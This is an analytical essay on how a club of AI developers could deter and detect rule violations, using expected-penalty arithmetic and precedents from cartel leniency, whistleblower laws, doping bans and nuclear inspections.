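Developers that see others excluded may become less open, and one that has broken a rule may pay to hide the violation. Suppose a violation is worth 20 to a developer, exclusion would cost it 30, and the club ordinarily detects such violations 40% of the time. The developer's expected loss from exclusion is 12, less than the 20 it gains, so it breaks the rule. It could then spend 12 to restrict the work to a few trusted employees and spread it over several sites, which would cut the chance of detection to 10%. That would reduce its expected loss by only 9, so hiding the violation isn't worth the money.

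If the club doubles the loss to 60, a developer that doesn't hide its violation expects to lose 24, which is more than the violation is worth. But if it spends 12 on hiding, it expects to lose only another 6, for a total of 18, so it still gains from the violation. Doubling the penalty therefore leads the developer to hide, and the club finds the violation a quarter as often as before.

The harsher penalty deters developers whose gain is between 12 and 18, but it makes those it fails to deter harder to catch. It also gives a developer that discovers an accidental breach a stronger reason to hide it.

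### What governments did after public criticism

Human rights campaigners face a related problem, because a government can respond to criticism by changing which abuses it commits. *Sticks and Stones*, by the political scientist Hafner-Burton, studied 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. It counted criticism from Amnesty International, Newsweek, The Economist and the UN Commission on Human Rights, and compared this with two yearly scores for each country. One score, from 0 to 8, measured political terror such as killings, torture and disappearances. The other, from 0 to 6, measured abuses of political rights, such as unfair elections.

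Governments often improved political rights after criticism, but they rarely reduced terror and sometimes increased it. The effects were small. Each additional source of criticism, out of three, was associated with a terror score 0.055 points higher the next year, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The increases in torture and disappearances were statistically significant but under 0.05 points on scales from 0 to 2. The improvement in political rights was clearer after three years than after one.

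Hafner-Burton offers two explanations. A government may be able to pass an election law but not control its police or armed groups, or it may make a minor, visible concession and use terror to cancel its effect. Nigeria's military ruler in the mid-1990s, Sani Abacha, held local elections under foreign pressure while his forces terrorised voters. His elected successor, Olusegun Obasanjo, reformed the political system but could not stop ethnic violence in the Niger Delta.

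The study cannot establish that criticism caused the extra terror. Critics may speak up when a government is already becoming more violent, and the violence might have been worse without the criticism. Hafner-Burton tried to correct for how critics choose their targets, but the correction was unreliable for terror. Publicity may also improve records of abuses, which would make conduct seem worse.

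Critics also overlooked some of the worst offenders. In 2000, eleven countries had the highest possible terror score, but only three were among Amnesty's ten main targets. North Korea, which let in very few outsiders, was among the other eight.

Other research is more encouraging about shaming. openDemocracy's *Shaming and blaming* reports that human rights organisations can change what states do, given the right partners and conditions, while Snyder (2019) describes the findings as mixed and the causes as hard to separate. According to UChicago News, leaders have the most influence when they shame allies, but they prefer to shame adversaries because they have less to lose. This often backfires. An American-led AI club might find it easiest to accuse Chinese laboratories, even though they would have the least reason to listen.

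An AI developer under pressure could also improve only what outsiders can see, for example by publishing longer safety documents while running fewer of the tests behind them. A club that wants to know about the tests has to give someone with that information a reason to disclose it.

### When a lone violator will report itself

One way to do this is to offer a smaller penalty, F, to violators that report themselves. A violator that stays silent loses L with probability p, so if it keeps its gain either way, it does better to report only if

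F ≤ pL.

If a violator has a 10% chance of being caught and would lose 30 if it were, the penalty for confessing, F, can be at most 3. The club therefore has to forgive at least nine-tenths of the full penalty to get a confession.

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, identify two advantages of such a scheme. Regulators spend less because they do not have to detect violators who report themselves. Violators also face less risk because they trade a small chance of a severe penalty for a small but certain one. A company that could not survive exclusion might therefore accept a penalty somewhat above 3.

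Suppose a club has 100 members, 20 of which have broken a rule. It inspects ten members at random each year and always finds a violation where there is one, so it catches two violators on average. If it sets F just below 3, all 20 report. The club can then keep the detection probability at 10% by inspecting eight of the 80 remaining members, instead of ten of the original 100. It still has to carry out these inspections even though all 80 are innocent, because otherwise violators would stop reporting.

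The scheme does not deter any more violations. A violator used to lose 3 on average and now loses almost exactly 3 for certain, so any developer that gains more than that will break the rule either way. But the club learns about 20 violations instead of two, and for AI this could be worth more than the saving on inspections. Other developers can check for the same mistake, and the club can warn people about a dangerous model.

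Leniency works badly if a confession also means giving up something valuable. Suppose the club makes every violator it identifies delete a model worth 10. A developer that stays silent has a 90% chance of keeping the model and a 10% chance of losing 30, for an average gain of 6, so the club would have to pay it 6 to confess. A developer that broke the rules by accident and got no benefit has nothing to give up. Self-reporting is therefore likely to reveal many more errors like Google's accidental training run than deliberate violations that produced a better model.

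A club should impose a larger penalty for a confession that comes after it has started asking questions. If rumours or an approaching inspection raise the chance of detection to 50%, the same violator would accept a penalty of up to 15 for confessing. A club that always offered 3 would encourage members to wait for signs that they might be caught.

### Cartels and the race to confess

Competition authorities have for decades offered leniency to companies that confess to joining a cartel, in which competitors secretly agree to fix prices or divide up a market. The United States began its programme in 1978 and strengthened it in 1993. Only the first company to confess can escape prosecution, so each member has to worry that another will confess first.

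That fear can make a violator willing to accept a much larger penalty for confessing. If the authorities have a 10% chance of finding a cartel, and each of a company's four partners independently has a 15% chance of reporting it, the chance of exposure is 53%. A company that would lose 30 if exposed would accept a penalty of almost 16 to confess first, compared with 3 if it were acting alone.

A laboratory experiment by Le Coq, Spagnolo and their colleagues supports this account. When the first member to report got immunity, high fines strongly deterred people from forming cartels even if the authorities had no chance of finding one themselves, apparently because participants feared that a partner would betray them. Without immunity, the chance of detection mattered more.

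It is harder to show that leniency deters real cartels, because researchers see only the ones that authorities discover. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, therefore looked at how discoveries change over time. As Frisch (2016) explains in a master's thesis, *The Effectiveness of the Dutch Leniency Program*, discoveries should jump at first if a new programme improves detection, then fall below their original level if it also deters new cartels.

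For example, suppose there are 100 cartels and authorities discover 10% of them a year, or ten. If leniency raises the rate to 15%, they discover 15 in the first year. If discoveries later fall to six a year while the rate stays at 15%, only 40 cartels remain.

Miller applied a model of this kind to all American cartel charges over 20 years and found a pattern consistent with both better detection and more deterrence. But discoveries would also fall if the surviving cartels had become better at hiding, and the figures alone cannot rule this out.

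Levenstein and Suslow studied more than 500 cartels that the American government prosecuted between 1961 and 2013. They found that the stronger leniency policy had no significant effect on when cartels broke up, but they found some signs that fewer formed. According to Frisch, Brenner found that European investigations became about a year and a half shorter after the first leniency programme began there in 1996, but found no evidence of deterrence. Leniency can make a cartel more attractive, because members know they can limit the damage by confessing if the authorities get close. Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall estimated that 80% to 90% of leniency applications to the US Department of Justice came after it had already opened an investigation.

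A developer that secretly trains a model alone has no partner that could report it. Offering leniency to the first company to confess is more relevant when a violation involves a second company, such as a cloud provider or a contractor that runs safety tests. If both knew about a serious incident and agreed to keep quiet, the offer would give each a reason to distrust the other.

Rewards can also encourage employees to disclose violations. Frisch describes a model by Aubert and colleagues in which the authorities reward staff who report a cartel, so the company has to pay them to stay silent. If ten people know about a violation that earns the company 10, and each could collect a reward of more than 1 for reporting it, keeping them all quiet would cost the company more than it had gained.

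### Legal protection for people who report AI companies

Most employees will want to know whether they could lose their job if they report a violation before they think about rewards. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most powerful models from punishing certain employees for reporting a breach of the act. It also protects those employees when they report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, defined as a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

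An employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

The act protects only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It does not cover contractors, or an engineer elsewhere in the company who notices a forbidden training run. California's general whistleblower law may help that engineer, but only if the engineer suspects a breach of some law. Skipping a test would count as a breach if the developer had promised the test in its published safety framework, because large developers must follow their own frameworks. Training a model on its written reasoning breaks no California rule unless the framework forbids it. If the framework doesn't, an employee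 would have to argue that the training created a catastrophic danger.

The European Union protects more people. Its 2019 Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, and it applies to current and former employees, trainees, contractors and suppliers' staff. A company that dismisses someone who made a report has to prove that it had another reason. The EU's AI Office opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025. An engineer in San Francisco could use it but would probably have to rely on American law if their employer retaliated.

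It is too early to judge either law by how it has been used. California's attorney general does not have to publish its first summary of reports until 2027, and the public would not normally hear about a confidential report to the AI Office.

Neither law pays people for information. The US Securities and Exchange Commission does, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes its programme as a precedent for AI. Whistleblowers receive 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their reports. In 2016 three people revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money, which led to a $415 million settlement and awards of $83 million. A club that punishes by exclusion collects no fines, so it would need to fund awards from another source, such as membership fees.

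Whistleblower programmes need little new technology, but Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that their success depends on how many people are involved in a violation and how loyal they are. A determined government might also stop employees from contacting an inspector. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews. If inspectors interview everybody who works on a model, managers will find it harder to tell who disclosed something, and employees with doubts won't have to approach an inspector themselves.

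### Making refusal the offence

Interviews and inspections need the developer's cooperation, and a violator has a reason to withhold it. But the club can tell when a developer refuses an inspection. It can therefore make admitting inspectors a condition of membership and exclude a developer for refusing, without proving anything about how it trained its models.

Sport already penalises refused inspections. An athlete who refuses a drug test can receive a four-year ban, the same length as the usual ban for deliberately taking a steroid. Athletes must also tell testers where to find them, and three failures in a year count as an offence. Christian Coleman, the 100-metre world champion, missed the Tokyo Olympics because of this rule, although nobody had shown that he doped.

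Another possibility, which Baker and colleagues mention, is to treat a refusal as evidence of the underlying violation, as nuclear inspectors have done. This is riskier for AI because honest developers also have secrets to protect. Suppose ten of 100 developers are violators, and nine of those refuse an inspection, as do 18 of the 90 honest ones. Only a third of the developers that refuse are then guilty. Excluding developers for the refusal itself does not require guessing whether they are guilty, and an honest developer can avoid the penalty by allowing the inspection.

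The penalty for refusing an inspection must be large enough to make violators admit the inspectors, and the inspectors must then have a good chance of finding the violation. The table assumes that a violator gains 10 and keeps that gain, that exclusion for a proven violation means a loss of 30, and that the club tries to inspect every member.

| Chance that an inspection finds the violation | Loss from refusing | Violator's better choice | Expected loss | Does this deter the violation? |
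|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | Refuse | 5 | No |
| 50% | 30 | Admit inspectors | 15 | Yes |
| 20% | 5 | Refuse | 5 | No |
| 20% | 30 | Admit inspectors | 6 | No |

A violator accepts or refuses inspection depending on which leaves it better off, so even a good inspection is pointless if the penalty for refusal is weak. In the bottom row, the violator lets the inspectors in because they will probably miss the violation. It may also get a clean report to show its customers.

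The United States has tested penalties for refused inspections on a large scale in its stock markets. For years, China prevented American regulators from inspecting the firms that audited Chinese companies listed in New York, citing state secrets among other reasons. A law Congress passed in 2020 threatened to ban a company's shares from American markets if regulators could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row, even if the government had not shown that the company had falsified its accounts.

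In August 2022, with well over 100 companies at risk, China agreed to let the inspectors in. They worked in Hong Kong that autumn. Their first reports covered eight audits by two firms, and seven of the audits had serious deficiencies. The threat had secured an inspection thorough enough to find problems.

It helped that the companies valued their American listings, that regulators could easily tell whether they had access, and that the law set a deadline. But two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would withdraw from the New York Stock Exchange. They blamed the cost and effort of staying listed, though many observers suspected that the Chinese government did not want foreigners to see the companies' records. The companies with the most sensitive information may therefore be the ones that accept exclusion rather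 than inspection.

### Secrets and shallow inspections

Inspectors could take a leading AI developer's secrets to a rival or a foreign government. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) discuss how to manage this risk when independent evaluators work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. The company can supervise them, keep them away from unrelated projects and limit what they take out of the building. It can also vet them and make them wait before joining a competitor.

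Charnock and colleagues recommend that a company give evaluators any information they request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should explain. A club could use the same principle to decide what counts as a refusal. A company that explained why it could not hand over a file would have to offer another way to answer the question, such as letting an inspector read the file on the company's computer. The club would also need to set deadlines so that a violator could not avoid exclusion by stalling. A company that missed a deadline or gave no reason for refusing would be in breach.

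Claims of national security are harder to test, because the inspectors may not be allowed to know enough to judge them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a short-notice inspection of almost any site in another member's territory. The host may cover sensitive equipment but must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying. No member demanded such an inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. A right to inspect does little if members don't use it because they fear harming diplomatic relations or having their own sites inspected.

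Exempting military work, as Trager and colleagues propose, avoids the argument, but a developer with a defence contract could then hide a forbidden training run in the exempt part of its business. The club could at least require the government to declare how much computing power the exempt work used, and question any sudden increase.

Inspections can also be too shallow to find anything. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, in what Charnock and colleagues call the first embedded assessment of a leading developer's internal systems. The employee found several previously unknown weaknesses. That is an impressive result for one person, but it is weak evidence about systems the assessment did not cover.

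In the later investigation at OpenAI, the investigators could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Neither company refused an inspection, so a rule against refusal would not have made these reviews more thorough. The club would need to specify the minimum access in advance, including which records and staff inspectors can see and how long they can stay.

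The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded assessments, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei has committed to a continuing arrangement. Charnock and colleagues want such assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every three months, which would make a missing report easy to notice. But the companies' promises are voluntary, and a developer that dismissed its evaluators would not automatically lose customers, chips or partners. Illinois' SB 315 goes further by requiring large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance.

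### Terms of return

A club that excludes a developer for a violation or a refused inspection has to decide when to let it back in. A fixed term is simple and limits the harm to a wrongly accused developer, but a guilty developer can wait for the term to end without changing anything.

If the club instead readmits a developer as soon as the developer has corrected the problem, the penalty may be too small. In the earlier example, where exclusion costs 5 a year, a developer that could satisfy the club within three months would lose only about 1.25. It could break the rule, keep the benefit and then correct the problem. A minimum term followed by proof of correction avoids both problems.

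Proof of renewed compliance is easy to define after a refused inspection, because the developer can admit the inspectors. It is harder to define when the developer used a forbidden training method. The developer might have to withdraw the model or retrain it while inspectors watch, and the inspectors could also check its recent training runs for the same method. A promise not to repeat the violation is worth little if nobody could detect a second one, so a returning developer should expect more frequent inspections than other members for several years.

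Russia's return to international sport shows what can go wrong when a violator is readmitted before it hands over evidence. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) declared Russia's national testing agency non-compliant in 2015, after evidence of state-supported doping. In September 2018 it reinstated the agency on condition that Russia hand over data from a Moscow laboratory by the end of the year. WADA obtained the data in January 2019, but somebody had altered or deleted hundreds of suspicious results, some only weeks earlier. WADA imposed new four-year penalties, which a sports court later reduced to two years.

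WADA discovered the tampering because a whistleblower had already given it an older copy of the database. An AI club could prepare for a similar dispute by having members in good standing deposit sealed copies of their training records with a trusted third party. If a developer later offered its records as proof of correction, inspectors could compare them with the sealed copies. The club should receive this proof before it readmits a violator, because it loses much of its leverage once it restores the benefits.

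WADA originally demanded that Russia accept an investigator's findings about the state's role, but it settled for a softer admission. Insisting on a confession is also a bad idea because a developer that the club has wrongly excluded cannot honestly confess. It would stay out permanently while a guilty developer willing to apologise returned, so evidence about present conduct is a fairer test.

A developer's customers may stay away even after a club formally readmits it, as some foreign money did after countries left FATF's grey list. The club cannot order customers to return, but it can publish what the developer corrected and how inspectors checked it.

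### Keeping watch on an excluded developer

Expulsion can leave a club knowing less about the party it most needs to watch. The Council of Europe, which oversees the European Court of Human Rights, expelled Russia in March 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine. The court can still hear cases about what Russia did until that September, but not about anything it has done since.

In 1993 North Korea refused to let nuclear inspectors visit two suspected waste sites, and the International Atomic Energy Agency found it in breach of its obligations without having inspected them. A later agreement with the United States kept some inspectors in the country, but North Korea expelled them at the end of 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty soon afterwards. It tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006, less than four years after the inspectors left. Nobody had expelled North Korea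 from the treaty, so harsher exclusion would not have kept the inspectors there.

An AI developer expelled from a club would no longer have a duty to report incidents or host evaluators. The club can avoid this by suspending benefits while keeping obligations in force. Banned athletes, for example, remain subject to drug tests, and a new violation can extend the ban. A suspended developer could lose access to chips or markets but still have to admit inspectors, and its return could depend on what they found.

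Such a developer has a reason to cooperate only if returning is worth something. In the example, permanent exclusion costs the company 50 and a three-year exclusion costs 13.6, so the prospect of returning after three years is worth about 36 at the start. The company risks losing that if it refuses inspection or if inspectors catch it in another violation. If the first exclusion is permanent, the company has nothing left to lose, and the club would have to rely on satellites, chip records and former employees to find out what it was doing.
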